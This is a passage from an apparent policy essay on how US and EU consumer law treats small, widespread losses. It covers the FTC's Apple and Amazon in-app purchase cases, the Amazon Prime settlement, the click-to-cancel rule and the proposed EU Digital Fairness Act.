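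Ramirez and Brill replied that the share of Apple's customers or revenue affected did not matter. They wrote that a vast user base does not give a company "license to injure large numbers of consumers". They seem right, because a small firm that sold only children's games and made $325 million from unauthorised purchases would clearly have caused substantial injury. On Wright's measure, Apple could do the same without causing substantial injury, because its phone sales would make the $325 million a small share of its revenue.

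### Threshold or balance?

The dispute over the figures reflected a disagreement about how the three conditions fit together. Wright considered an injury "substantial" only if it was large compared with the benefits of the practice, a reading he took from a 2003 speech by Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Ramirez and Brill held that the FTC must establish substantial injury before weighing it against any benefits.

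The wording of Section 5(n) supports Ramirez and Brill's reading. It requires a substantial injury that benefits do not outweigh, and if "substantial" already meant "large compared with the benefits", the separate requirement to weigh the two would add nothing. But Wright's reading could sometimes be better for consumers, because it would let the FTC treat even a modest harm as substantial if the practice had no benefits, as in a straightforward fraud.

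Wright's underlying worry also has some merit. If the FTC may add up losses across users, almost any flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users will meet the injury threshold. Whether the practice is lawful will then depend on the other two conditions, and a careful regulator would have to examine the benefits closely. Wright complained that the FTC had not done so. It had run no survey or experiment to find out whether Apple's customers wanted more warnings.

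Maureen Ohlhausen, who voted with the majority, argued that the FTC should weigh only the benefits of the practice at issue, which was Apple's failure to tell parents about the fifteen-minute window. The harm from not telling parents had to be compared with the benefits of not telling them, not with the benefits of iPhones, the App Store or even the window itself.

Wright answered that on-screen messages are part of what people buy from Apple. A company known for simple design might lose customers if it cluttered its screens, so its choices about disclosure could affect all its sales.

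That is possible, but adding a few words to a password prompt must have very little effect. The order also let Apple keep the fifteen-minute window, as long as it told account holders about it at least once per device. Ohlhausen's approach also matters for engagement tactics, because nearly every popular app does its users some good, and if a company could count all of that good in defence of one manipulative feature, the FTC would almost never win.

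The commissioners also disagreed about whether parents could have protected themselves. Wright thought most could have done so with common sense and "a modicum of diligence". They had typed in a password when asked, and Apple emailed them receipts and explained the window in its terms and conditions. He accepted that the injury might have been unavoidable before March 2011, when Apple did not yet ask for a password at the first purchase. Ramirez and Brill replied that people cannot avoid something they do not know about, and that a passage in the terms and conditions was not adequate notice.

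Wright's last argument, about innovation, was that companies cannot foresee every problem in a complicated product, so they release it and fix what goes wrong, as Apple had started to do. Ohlhausen agreed with the principle but not with how Wright applied it to Apple. By March 2011 Apple had received more than ten thousand complaints, and when it redesigned the process it still did not tell parents about the window.

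### A penny per purchase

Wright also tried to work out how much annoyance an extra warning would have to cause before it did more harm than good. He assumed that 0.08% of customers made unauthorised purchases, that all of them got refunds, and that each spent half an hour doing so. He priced the half hour at $11.95, the average American wage at the time. The warning saves each of those customers $11.95 and costs every other customer some amount *y*. The two sides are equal when

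0.0008 × $11.95 = 0.9992 × *y*

which gives a value for *y* of just under one cent. If the warning bothered the typical customer by more than that for each transaction, Wright concluded, it would be counterproductive.

One cent at that wage is about a second and a half. Wright was thus willing to add up a second and a half of irritation across all of Apple's customers and weigh the total against the injury to parents. It is hard to accept adding up small harms to satisfied users while objecting to doing the same for dissatisfied ones.

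The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. The 0.08% is a share of device revenue, which Wright used as a stand-in for a share of customers. With the 4.6% he calculated for App Store sales, the break-even cost rises from one cent to about 58 cents, or almost a minute and a half of reading. The calculation also leaves out parents who lost the price of the purchase because they never noticed the charge or never got a refund.

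Still, Wright, unlike the majority, put a dollar value on time. At the same wage, the 4.3 hours a year that each user loses in the earlier companion app example would be worth about $104, eight times what Orkin took from each customer in a year. If American law counted lost time as it counts lost money, a loss of this size would not be too small for an unfairness claim.

### Amazon and the time spent on refunds

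The Apple settlement bound only Apple, and no court had ruled on the commissioners' arguments. Google also settled in 2014. The FTC sued Amazon that July over children's purchases in its app store, and Amazon contested the case.

In April 2016 John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle, held Amazon liable for billing customers without their consent, applying the formula from *Neovi* about small harms to many people. According to Carrier Management (2016), he found that the millions of dollars billed, the thousands of complaints, and the time customers had spent seeking refunds combined to show substantial injury.

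Amazon had argued that its customers suffered no injury because it gave refunds generously. In the passages that the FTC selected from the ruling, Coughenour replied that Amazon was confusing the customers who complained with everyone it had injured, since many customers probably never knew they had bought anything. He added that for those who did get a refund, the time it took "constitutes additional injury".

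Judge Coughenour also rejected the claim that customers benefited from a quick and seamless process, because Amazon could have offered one and still asked for their consent. Here he weighed only the benefits of the disputed practice, much as Ohlhausen had proposed.

The word "additional" limits the ruling on lost time, which counted because customers spent it recovering money that Amazon should not have taken. The ruling is still useful for small harms. A company that overcharges a million people by two dollars and repays whoever asks has not undone the damage, because getting the refund may take more than two dollars' worth of effort.

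Amazon's strongest legal argument was that the three conditions in Section 5(n) were not enough to make a practice unfair. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2016), Amazon claimed that the FTC also had to prove some kind of culpable conduct. The statute's wording gives this argument some support, because it denies the FTC authority "unless" the conditions hold but does not declare every practice that meets them unfair. Judge Coughenour disagreed with Amazon and applied the three conditions alone. If Amazon had won on this point, the FTC would have found it much harder to act against designs that cause small losses by accident or whose purpose it cannot prove.

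The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne was not impressed by the FTC's victory. His *FTC v Amazon* (2016) pointed out that the court had also ruled for Amazon on a significant part of the case. It refused the FTC a permanent injunction because, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the judge saw no real danger that Amazon would break the law in the same way again.

The FTC asked for a lump sum of $26.5 million. According to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016), Coughenour refused in November 2016 and instead ordered a year-long process through which parents could claim their money back. Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017, and the FTC announced that more than $70 million in charges might qualify for refunds.

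This may have been better for consumers than $26.5 million, but it depended on people making claims. Apple had to pay out its full $32.5 million even if too few parents claimed refunds, while Amazon could keep whatever its customers did not claim. That difference is important when losses are only a few dollars, because so many people do not bother to claim. Refunds in both cases covered only the charges, not customers' time, although Coughenour counted that time in deciding whether Amazon was liable.

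The FTC could not obtain refunds in the same way today. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to get refunds in federal court allows only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds for an unfair practice, but it must generally go through its own administrative process first and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Whether consumers get any money back therefore often depends on the company's culpability, which Coughenour found irrelevant to liability.

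### Has lost time ever been enough?

The FTC did not win any of the leading cases on lost time or attention alone. Orkin's customers paid higher fees, Neovi's victims had money taken from their accounts, and the complaints about Apple and Amazon began with charges. The later Amazon Prime case, in which the FTC objected to a long and confusing cancellation process, also concerned paying subscribers.

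The nearest precedent may be the FTC's 2001 suit against John Zuccarini, who had registered thousands of misspelled versions of popular web addresses. People who mistyped an address arrived at a site that opened window after window of advertisements, and closing one window could open several more. The FTC called this unfair and deceptive. In 2002 a court barred Zuccarini from the practice and ordered him to give up more than $1.8 million in profits from the scheme.

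The visitors had mostly lost time and patience, not money, but a court could easily treat the case as being about more than lost time. Zuccarini had also misled visitors about where they were going, some of the advertisements were for pornography and gambling, and many of the addresses were ones children might type.

A case based only on lost time would be difficult under each of the three conditions. The FTC would first have to show that users had lost the time rather than enjoyed it, which is harder for half an hour of watching videos than for half an hour on the telephone recovering $20. The company would then argue that users could avoid the injury by closing the app. This argument would be stronger than Apple's, because anyone can see that an app is still open. Finally, the company would point to the many users who liked the feature.

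None of these difficulties has to defeat a claim. The FTC could answer the first with evidence that people regret the time, and the second with evidence that the design hides the loss or makes it hard to stop. It could not rely on *Orkin* instead, because that judgment supports adding up injuries but does not help decide what an injury is.

### The FTC in 2025 and 2026

On 4 June 2025 the FTC held a workshop called "The Attention Economy: How Big Tech Firms Exploit Children and Hurt Families". Under the Biden administration it had planned an earlier version subtitled "Monopolizing Kids' Time Online", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration FTC pitches online regulations aimed at protecting minors*. The new title dropped the word "time", and speeches by the chairman and one commissioner suggest that the change was substantive.

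In his opening speech, *The Attention Economy* (2025), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson talked mostly about children's personal data and parents' control over what their children do online. He did not describe lost time as an injury. He warned against regulating "too heavily and too broadly", and wanted to limit both regulation and enforcement to "the noble goal of protecting children", which does not cover an adult who loses five minutes a night to a chatbot.

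One of the cases Ferguson praised came closer to addressing a harm other than lost money. The FTC had acted against NGL Labs, whose app sent teenagers fake anonymous messages designed to make them doubt their social worth. But NGL did this to persuade them to pay to find out who had written the messages, so the emotional harm was again tied to a charge.

Mark Meador, another commissioner, went further, speaking for himself. In *The Attention Economy*, Meador (2025) compared social media companies to tobacco companies and argued that their business depends on keeping children hooked. He quoted internal Meta research in which teenagers disliked how much time they spent on the app but felt they had to be present. This comes close to describing lost time as an injury, because the teenagers themselves regretted it.

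Most of Meador's case, however, rested on depression, anxiety and suicide. He cited large increases in all three among young people since 2010 and linked them to smartphones and social media, while admitting that it is hard to isolate either as a cause. These harms are severe enough that the FTC would not need footnote 12 if it could prove that a design caused them. Meador also described how a company had allegedly targeted advertisements at teenagers who felt worthless. He asked whether this was "unfair and deceptive" and left his audience to decide.

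All three commissioners then in office spoke at the workshop, but no technology companies did, according to *FTC Reviews Its Approach to Kids’ Online Activity*, a law firm's summary. McCarter & English, another law firm, noted that the FTC announced no enforcement actions, proposed rules or formal guidance there.

In spring 2026 the FTC was a little more specific about how it would approach online services for children. According to Mondaq's *FTC's "Top Priority"*, a report on talks that Meador and other officials gave at a privacy conference, the agency will ask whether a service's design harms children, what causes the harm, and whether the FTC has the power to address that cause. On the last point, the report describes the agency as likely to look for false statements about children's privacy or a lack of openness about how a service handles it. The officials also discussed chatbots. The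 FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.

This approach suits deception better than unfairness. A company that lies about its privacy practices has reason to worry, but one that uses well-timed messages to keep users online may not, as long as it is honest about their data. The FTC was also short of commissioners in February 2026, when three of its five seats were vacant, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (February 9-13, 23-27, 2026)* (2026).

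## Subscription traps and American rules that need no proof of injury

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had tricked people into joining Prime, its paid membership programme, and obstructed those who tried to leave. Each customer's loss was usually modest, as in *Orkin*, but this time the FTC did not have to argue that small losses add up to substantial injury. It could rely on a statute about online subscriptions that does not mention substantial injury.

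### Joining Prime and leaving it

The case covered four ways of signing up for Prime: a page that interrupted shoppers on their way to the checkout, the page where they chose a delivery speed, a single-page checkout, and the sign-up process for Prime Video. On some screens, shoppers could decline only by clicking words to the effect of "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The FTC alleged that many people joined without realising it.

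Cancelling Prime took longer than joining. According to the FTC's complaint, the cancellation process that Amazon used for several years had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon named it "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*. Clicking a button marked "End Membership" did not end the membership. Customers had to confirm their decision three times before it took effect, according to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

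Six clicks take perhaps a minute, which is hardly an injury in itself, but anyone who gave up halfway or accepted an offer to stay by mistake went on paying. Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year at the time of the settlement, according to Fortune (2025).

### What the FTC has to prove

Congress passed the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) in 2010, after Senate investigators found that three companies had made about $1.4 billion from online membership clubs that many shoppers did not know they had joined. The act covers online sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Examples include automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions.

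ROSCA prohibits a seller from charging anyone through a negative option unless the seller clearly discloses all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, gets the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provides a simple way to stop recurring charges.

All three duties concern what the seller does, and a seller who fails in any one of them breaks the law. The FTC does not have to prove any of the three conditions of the unfairness test. Congress in effect decided that the small losses added up to a serious problem when it passed the statute, so the FTC does not have to total them for each company.

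ROSCA's drawback is that it also covers charges that harmed nobody. If Amazon asked for a customer's card number before stating the terms, the charge violates ROSCA even if the customer already knew all about Prime and was delighted with it. This seems acceptable because a seller can comply by stating the terms first and providing a cancel button that works. It would be harder to justify if compliance were expensive or spoiled the product for people who liked it.

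Proving deception also requires no measured loss, as long as the misleading point is material to people's choices. In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC reasoned that if people would have chosen differently without the deception, they have already been injured. A seller who understates a price by fifty cents can therefore be liable, even if no one loses more than that.

But there has to be something misleading. A company that openly makes customers telephone during office hours to cancel may deceive nobody, though it may well breach ROSCA's requirement of a simple way to cancel. The companion app's goodnight message in the earlier example doesn't charge anyone, so if it also contained nothing misleading, neither law would apply.

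### The rulings before trial

Judge John Chun, of the federal court in Seattle, ruled on several issues on 17 September 2025, five days before the trial. He rejected Amazon's contract-law argument that ROSCA did not apply to Prime, calling it an "artful application of contract law" (quoted in Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*). He held that Prime was plainly a service sold online through a negative option.

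He also held that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon had argued that the terms were "ubiquitous" on its website and in its advertising, and that it disclosed them when it obtained consent to use a customer's billing details. According to Courthouse News, Chun found that these arguments did not fit the text of the statute and that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on this point.

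This ruling shows how little ROSCA depends on harm, because the breach was showing screens in the wrong order. Some customers may have read the terms a few seconds later and gladly agreed to them. The FTC would have struggled to call that a substantial injury, but under ROSCA it won on this issue without a trial.

Chun left the jury to decide whether Amazon's cancellation process was simple. He also held that two of the three executives the FTC had sued would be personally liable if Amazon was, because they had known of the problems or been recklessly indifferent to them. The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury could decide, so it remains open whether three confirmations are too many. That question matters most for designs that take up people's time.

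### The sum per person and the total

The settlement consists of a $1 billion civil penalty, which goes to the government, and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million consumers had joined Prime unintentionally or had trouble cancelling it. The refund money comes to about $43 per consumer, and the whole settlement to about $71.

The refund per person is close to the $53 that Orkin took from each customer, but the fund is about 200 times Orkin's extra revenue because many more people were involved.

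The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) originally capped each refund at $51, about three and a half months of membership. The FTC said the fund provided "full relief", which is hard to accept because anyone who had paid for a year of Prime without noticing would have lost more than twice the cap. Paying $51 to all 35 million people would also have taken almost $1.8 billion, more than the fund held.

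Amazon could afford the $2.5 billion settlement, which equals about 33 hours of its sales, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Whether the settlement deters other companies depends more on how much Amazon earned from unwanted memberships, which the parties did not establish.

In theory, the penalty could have been far larger. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, and if each unwanted membership had counted as one violation, the limit for 35 million of them would have been nearly $1.9 trillion. No court would impose that, because judges must consider a company's ability to pay, among other things. Still, ROSCA does allow one form of aggregation, since the number of people affected can multiply the penalty even though it has no bearing on whether a company broke the law.

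To obtain a penalty, the FTC must also show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. Amazon's internal documents would have helped the FTC show this. In one, an employee called subscription driving "a bit of a shady world", and another described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from some facts stated in the order. For ten years it must offer a clear button for declining Prime, show the price and renewal terms on the sign-up page, and let people cancel through the same medium they used to join. Cancellation must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming". The order thus treats wasted time as a design fault, without requiring anyone to calculate what that time was worth. Amazon said it had already made the necessary changes (Ho, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC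 allegations*, Associated Press).

### Refunds that people did not collect

A company can be liable under ROSCA without proof of harm, but refunds still require some way of deciding who lost money. The order used a rough test based on how often people had used Prime's benefits, such as free delivery or video. Customers who had signed up through one of the four disputed routes and used no more than three benefits in any twelve-month period would receive a refund automatically. Those who had used up to ten could fill in a claim form, as could people who had tried and failed to cancel.

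The idea was that someone who hardly used Prime probably did not want it. That is sensible, but it can miss people who did not know they were members and kept getting faster delivery because Amazon applied it to their orders. It also excludes people who knew they were members and made some use of Prime, but would still have chosen not to pay for it.

Automatic refunds only partly avoided the problem in the earlier Amazon case, where parents had to claim their money. By 9 September 2026 Amazon had issued more than $845 million in refunds, but consumers had accepted only about $235.5 million, or 28%, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon $2.5B FTC Settlement*. Refunds were still capped at $51, so Amazon must have sent at least 16 million payments, most of which people had not accepted.

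Payments arrive by PayPal, Venmo or cheque and expire after 60 days. Some recipients probably overlooked the message or thought it was a scam, and others may not have thought a few dollars worth the effort. The rational apathy that keeps people from complaining about small losses seems to persist even when the money is already on its way to them.

A revised order, announced on 17 September 2026, extended automatic refunds to customers who had used up to twenty benefits in a year. It also raised the maximum refund by $149, to $200, according to the FTC. The increase is not guaranteed. If consumers have accepted less than $1 billion by the end of March 2027, Amazon must divide the difference among eligible people who accepted an earlier refund.

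This will bring some people much closer to what they lost, but the extra money goes to those who have already collected their payment, and it does little for people who missed the first one. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Prime Customers May Get up to $200 Automatically*, refunds issued before 25 June 2026 became void if nobody had accepted them by 15 September. Under the original order, once consumers have received $1 billion, any money left in the fund at the end goes back to Amazon, which could recover up to $500 million.

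### AMG Capital and the recovery of money

The FTC could seek refunds from Amazon directly in court because ROSCA treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule. For other unfair or deceptive practices, it lost that option in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

*AMG* also involved a negative option. Scott Tucker's companies offered short-term loans that customers seemed able to repay in a single payment, but the fine print said the loans renewed automatically, with further charges, unless the customer opted out. Between 2008 and 2012 the companies made more than five million loans and collected over $1.3 billion in deceptive charges, or about $260 per loan. A lower court ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion.

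The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that order. The FTC had relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows courts to grant a "permanent injunction". The justices held that an injunction stops future conduct and does not repay past losses. They added that Section 19 of the Act allows refunds under certain conditions, and that it would make little sense to let the FTC avoid those conditions by using a provision that does not mention money.

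This reading of the statute is persuasive, but it works badly when many people each lose a little. People who lose small sums rarely sue, so if the FTC cannot recover the money, the company will usually keep it. The FTC's power to recover money now depends heavily on which law a company has broken. Section 19 lets it seek refunds straight away for breaches of ROSCA or of an FTC rule, and it can seek civil penalties too. For an unfair practice that neither covers, the FTC normally has to use a slower administrative process to get refunds.

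Cooley's *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) observes that the FTC's recent subscription cases have centred on ROSCA. The possibility of refunds is probably one reason. Chegg, an online study service, agreed in September 2025 to pay $7.5 million. The FTC alleged that Chegg made cancellation hard to find and kept charging nearly 200,000 people after they asked to cancel. The payment is about $38 per person, close to the average in the Prime case, though Amazon's total refund fund is 200 times larger.

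Companies can still agree to refunds where ROSCA does not apply. Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC allegations that confusing buttons in its video game Fortnite led players to buy items by accident, sometimes with a single press, and that it locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. In June 2025 the FTC sent out about 969,000 refunds worth more than $126 million, an average of about $130. The FTC's claims came under the unfairness test, so it might have needed years of litigation to get the same money from a company that refused to settle.

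### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC had tried to set a clearer standard for all subscriptions. In October 2024 it voted three to two to replace its 1973 negative option rule, which covers only "prenotification" plans. In these plans, as in old book clubs, the seller announces the next item and sends it unless the customer says no.

The new rule, widely known as "click to cancel", would have covered all negative options, whether sold online, by telephone or in person. It prohibited false statements about any material fact and required clear disclosure and separate consent. Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up. ROSCA, by contrast, applies only to online sales and does not define a "simple" way to cancel.

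A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, less than a week before companies had to comply. In *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Eighth Circuit ruled against the FTC because it had not published a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC must publish one when it proposes to amend a rule and the amendment would affect the national economy by $100 million or more a year. The court did not decide whether the rule was a good one or whether the FTC had the power to make it.

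The FTC had initially estimated that the effect would be smaller, because most sellers already had some form of disclosure, consent and cancellation. An administrative law judge who held hearings on the costs disagreed. The FTC had counted 106,000 businesses that offered negative options. Even at the lowest professional rates, their total cost would exceed $100 million unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of work from lawyers, web developers and other specialists. The judge thought it unrealistic that they would need so few hours.

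The FTC could keep its cost estimate low by assuming that nearly all businesses already complied, but it had justified the rule by arguing that abuses were widespread. The judge noted that these claims were inconsistent.

One hundred million dollars divided among 106,000 businesses is about $940 each. That is not a serious burden for most companies, but the law adds the costs together, and the total gave businesses a procedural protection. A $940 cost to one company counted towards the threshold in the same way as the $12 million to $25 million that a trade association predicted for each major cable operator.

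The $100 million figure is only partly comparable to the test for consumer harm. It does not determine whether anyone has been injured, and the FTC can still make a rule whose effects exceed it. It covers effects on the economy, not just business costs, and the analysis it triggers must also cover benefits to consumers. But Congress wrote this precise total into the statute, while leaving the FTC and the courts to decide how many small losses amount to "substantial injury."

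The FTC told the court that its mistake had made no difference, because in the final analysis published with the finished rule, even the lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times the highest estimate of the costs. The Eighth Circuit replied that businesses had lost the chance to comment on cheaper alternatives before the FTC made up its mind, and that their comments might have mattered in a three-to-two vote. The court also worried that excusing the omission could let the agency avoid scrutiny in future by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

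That worry is reasonable, but the remedy hurt consumers. The FTC could have published the missing analysis after the administrative law judge's decision and invited comments. That would have delayed the rule but might have saved it.

### Starting again

The decision brought back the 1973 rule. ROSCA and state subscription laws still apply, as Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) points out, so the ruling did not make subscription traps lawful. It mainly left the FTC without a single national standard or a clear test of how easy cancelling has to be.

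On 11 March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice, the first formal step towards a rule, and gave the public until 13 April to comment. The notice contains no draft text. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the agency asks whether it needs a new rule, or whether guidance, consumer education and enforcement of existing laws would be enough. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the agency could propose a rule or stop after reading the comments.

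The agency's leaders are more cautious than their predecessors. Ferguson, now the chairman, voted against the 2024 rule. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* quotes Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that automatic subscriptions can lower transaction costs and spare people interruptions in service. Subscriptions that people want do have these benefits, and would still have them if they were easy to cancel.

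Any new rule is likely to take a long time. The FTC published its previous advance notice in 2019, received only seventeen comments, and still took five years to adopt the rule.

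## European consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Under EU consumer law, a commercial practice can be unfair without causing any loss, so the question of whether small losses add up largely does not arise. Fairness under the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* of 2005 depends on whether a practice is likely to change people's decisions. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. The Directive still applies because the proposal has not become law.

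### A test of decisions, not losses

An annex to the Directive lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Outside that list, a practice can be unfair because it misleads people, puts aggressive pressure on them, or falls short of "professional diligence", the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader. In each of these three cases, an authority must also show that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Transactional decisions include whether and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or use a contractual right, and a decision to do nothing also counts.

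Under Article 11 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can stop a practice without proof that anyone lost anything or that the trader was careless. Suppose a hotel website falsely claims that only two rooms are left, and a visitor hurries to book one. The claim is misleading even if the room turns out to be cheap and comfortable.

There is still a threshold, but it concerns how much a practice influences consumers. If the practice is neither misleading nor aggressive, an authority must show that it materially distorts their behaviour, a test later adopted in the AI Act. Recital 6, in the preamble, also acknowledges that the impact on consumers may sometimes be negligible. A company could cite that recital to defend a very slight nudge, but a recital cannot add a condition to the articles.

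The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to recital 18, the test is not statistical, so a judge can decide how such a person would typically react without commissioning a survey.

Because the law judges a practice by its effect on a notional average consumer, whether the practice is lawful does not depend on how many real people it affects. A false countdown that would hurry the average consumer into buying is unlawful whether 300 people saw it or 300 million. A regulator does not have to add up what those people spent or decide what to compare the total with, which the FTC's commissioners argued over in the Apple case.

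However, the Directive can miss severe harm to a few people. A design that leaves 1% of users unable to stop but has no effect on the other 99% does not affect the average consumer. Article 5(3) partly corrects for this by having authorities consider the average member of a vulnerable group instead. It applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of that group, the group is clearly identifiable and vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could have foreseen the effect. But people who cannot put an app down may have no such trait in common. The AI Act's ban is roughly the opposite, in that it can catch severe harm to a few people but miss small harms to many.

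### One customer and about 18 euros

In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the Directive to a very small loss in *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13). A Hungarian cable television customer wanted his contract to end when the period he had paid for ran out. He asked the company, UPC, which period his last invoice covered, and UPC gave him an end date that was too late. He cancelled from that date, and UPC billed him 5,243 forints, about 18 euros, for the extra time.

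The Court held that UPC's answer was a misleading practice even though it concerned only one customer. It reasoned that the Directive sets no minimum number of victims and that one customer would find it extremely hard to prove that the company had harmed others. It made no difference that UPC had not meant to mislead the customer or that he could have found out the right date himself. Advocate General Nils Wahl had advised the Court that an isolated mistake in dealing with one customer was not a commercial practice.

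That reasoning helps when a practice costs each person little, because the evidence about other victims is usually on the company's servers. A regulator can start from one customer's loss of 18 euros without having to find the other victims. However, the case was about a false statement, which makes it easy to see what the company did wrong. The reasoning is less helpful when a design contains nothing false.

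### How rational is the average consumer?

If the law assumed that the average consumer never made mistakes, most dark patterns would be lawful, because a perfectly attentive shopper would untick a pre-ticked box and ignore a countdown timer. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in November 2024 in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). An Italian bank had offered customers a personal loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, called this an aggressive practice because customers might think they needed the insurance to get the loan, and fined the bank 4.7 million euros.

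The Court held that cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in thinking, can impair even a reasonably observant person's judgement. But it did not accept that offering the two products together is always aggressive, or even unfair. An authority must show that the practice is likely, in the circumstances, to distort such a person's behaviour. If the authority finds a breach, it can require a cooling-off period between signing the two contracts, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well.

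A regulator can therefore use psychological research to explain why a design works, but it cannot win a case merely by naming a bias. This is a sensible compromise, since nearly all advertising exploits some bias. BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European consumer associations, wants the law to go further. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online.

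### Scrolling as a transactional decision

A waste of time can fall under the Directive only if the decision to spend that time is a transactional decision. The Court moved toward treating it as one in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a laptop that an Italian supermarket had advertised at a discount. A customer who went to the shop during the promotion lost no money but made a wasted trip, because the laptop was not available. The Court held that a transactional decision includes decisions directly related to buying something, in particular the decision to enter a shop.

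In its 2021 guidance on the Directive, the Commission applied the same idea to online services. It counts viewing an advertisement, clicking on a link and continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as transactional decisions. An engagement tactic that keeps people on an app can therefore be an unfair practice even if nobody pays for anything. The Commission also accepts that authorities may judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it targets.

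The guidance does not bind courts, and it stretches the Directive's definition of a transactional decision, which mentions buying, paying and keeping but not watching or reading. The proposed act would settle the question. Its Article 3(3) confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

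EU consumer law recognizes lost time more clearly than any other law discussed so far. In the American cases, courts and the FTC mostly treated lost time as an addition to lost money. An authority applying EU consumer law can start from the lost time itself. Because the test concerns the user's decision to stay, the authority does not have to count the hours lost or put a monetary value on them.

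### Proving distortion

The authority must show that the average consumer would probably have decided differently. For example, a video service that starts the next episode automatically may find in an internal experiment that people watch for longer when the feature is on. This is good evidence that the feature changes behaviour, but viewers can see that another episode is starting, and many are pleased. The authority would still have to explain why the feature is misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, and why it impairs people's judgement when it may only be saving them a click.

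The company usually has the best evidence of how its design affects users. Under the present Directive, authorities can require traders to back up their factual claims, but an autoplay feature involves no such claim. Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a broader power in the new proposal, under which a judge or authority could demand information about how an online practice works and how it affects consumers' behaviour. This could matter because it would give them access to the results of the company's own experiments.

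*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a November 2025 opinion article in EUobserver, argues that proving manipulation takes years and that new manipulative features appear faster than regulators can deal with the old ones.

### Penalties that depend on the country

Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking the Directive. The Italian authority can fine a company up to 10 million euros, while Poland's consumer authority can impose fines of up to 10% of annual turnover for practices that harm consumers' collective interests. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations enforce most of these rules by suing for injunctions, and authorities can impose fines only in coordinated European cases.

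For those coordinated cases, EU law requires every country to allow a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least 2 million euros if turnover figures are unavailable. This rule dates from 2019 and took effect in 2022. According to a Commission report published by the Council of the EU, the legislation that introduced it is still at a relatively early stage of application, partly because many countries adopted it late.

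A regulator does not need to show that many people were affected to establish a breach of the Directive, but the number matters more when the regulator sets a penalty. The Directive lists the scale of the infringement among the factors that authorities should consider at that stage, along with its gravity, its duration and the company's financial gain. The AI Act's rules on fines do much the same, so a large number of victims can increase a fine under either law.

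### What the new act would replace

The European Commission writes in the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the Directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. The act would keep the Directive's main rules and its list of banned practices, and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, subscriptions, influencers and pricing. Despite its title, it would also cover offline trade, and Sibony and colleagues think "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be a more accurate name.

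A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas each country had to turn the Directive into its own national law. Using a regulation would reduce differences in interpretation. The more important reason for the change, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an analysis of the articles, is that the Commission wants to enforce the rules itself in some cases, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

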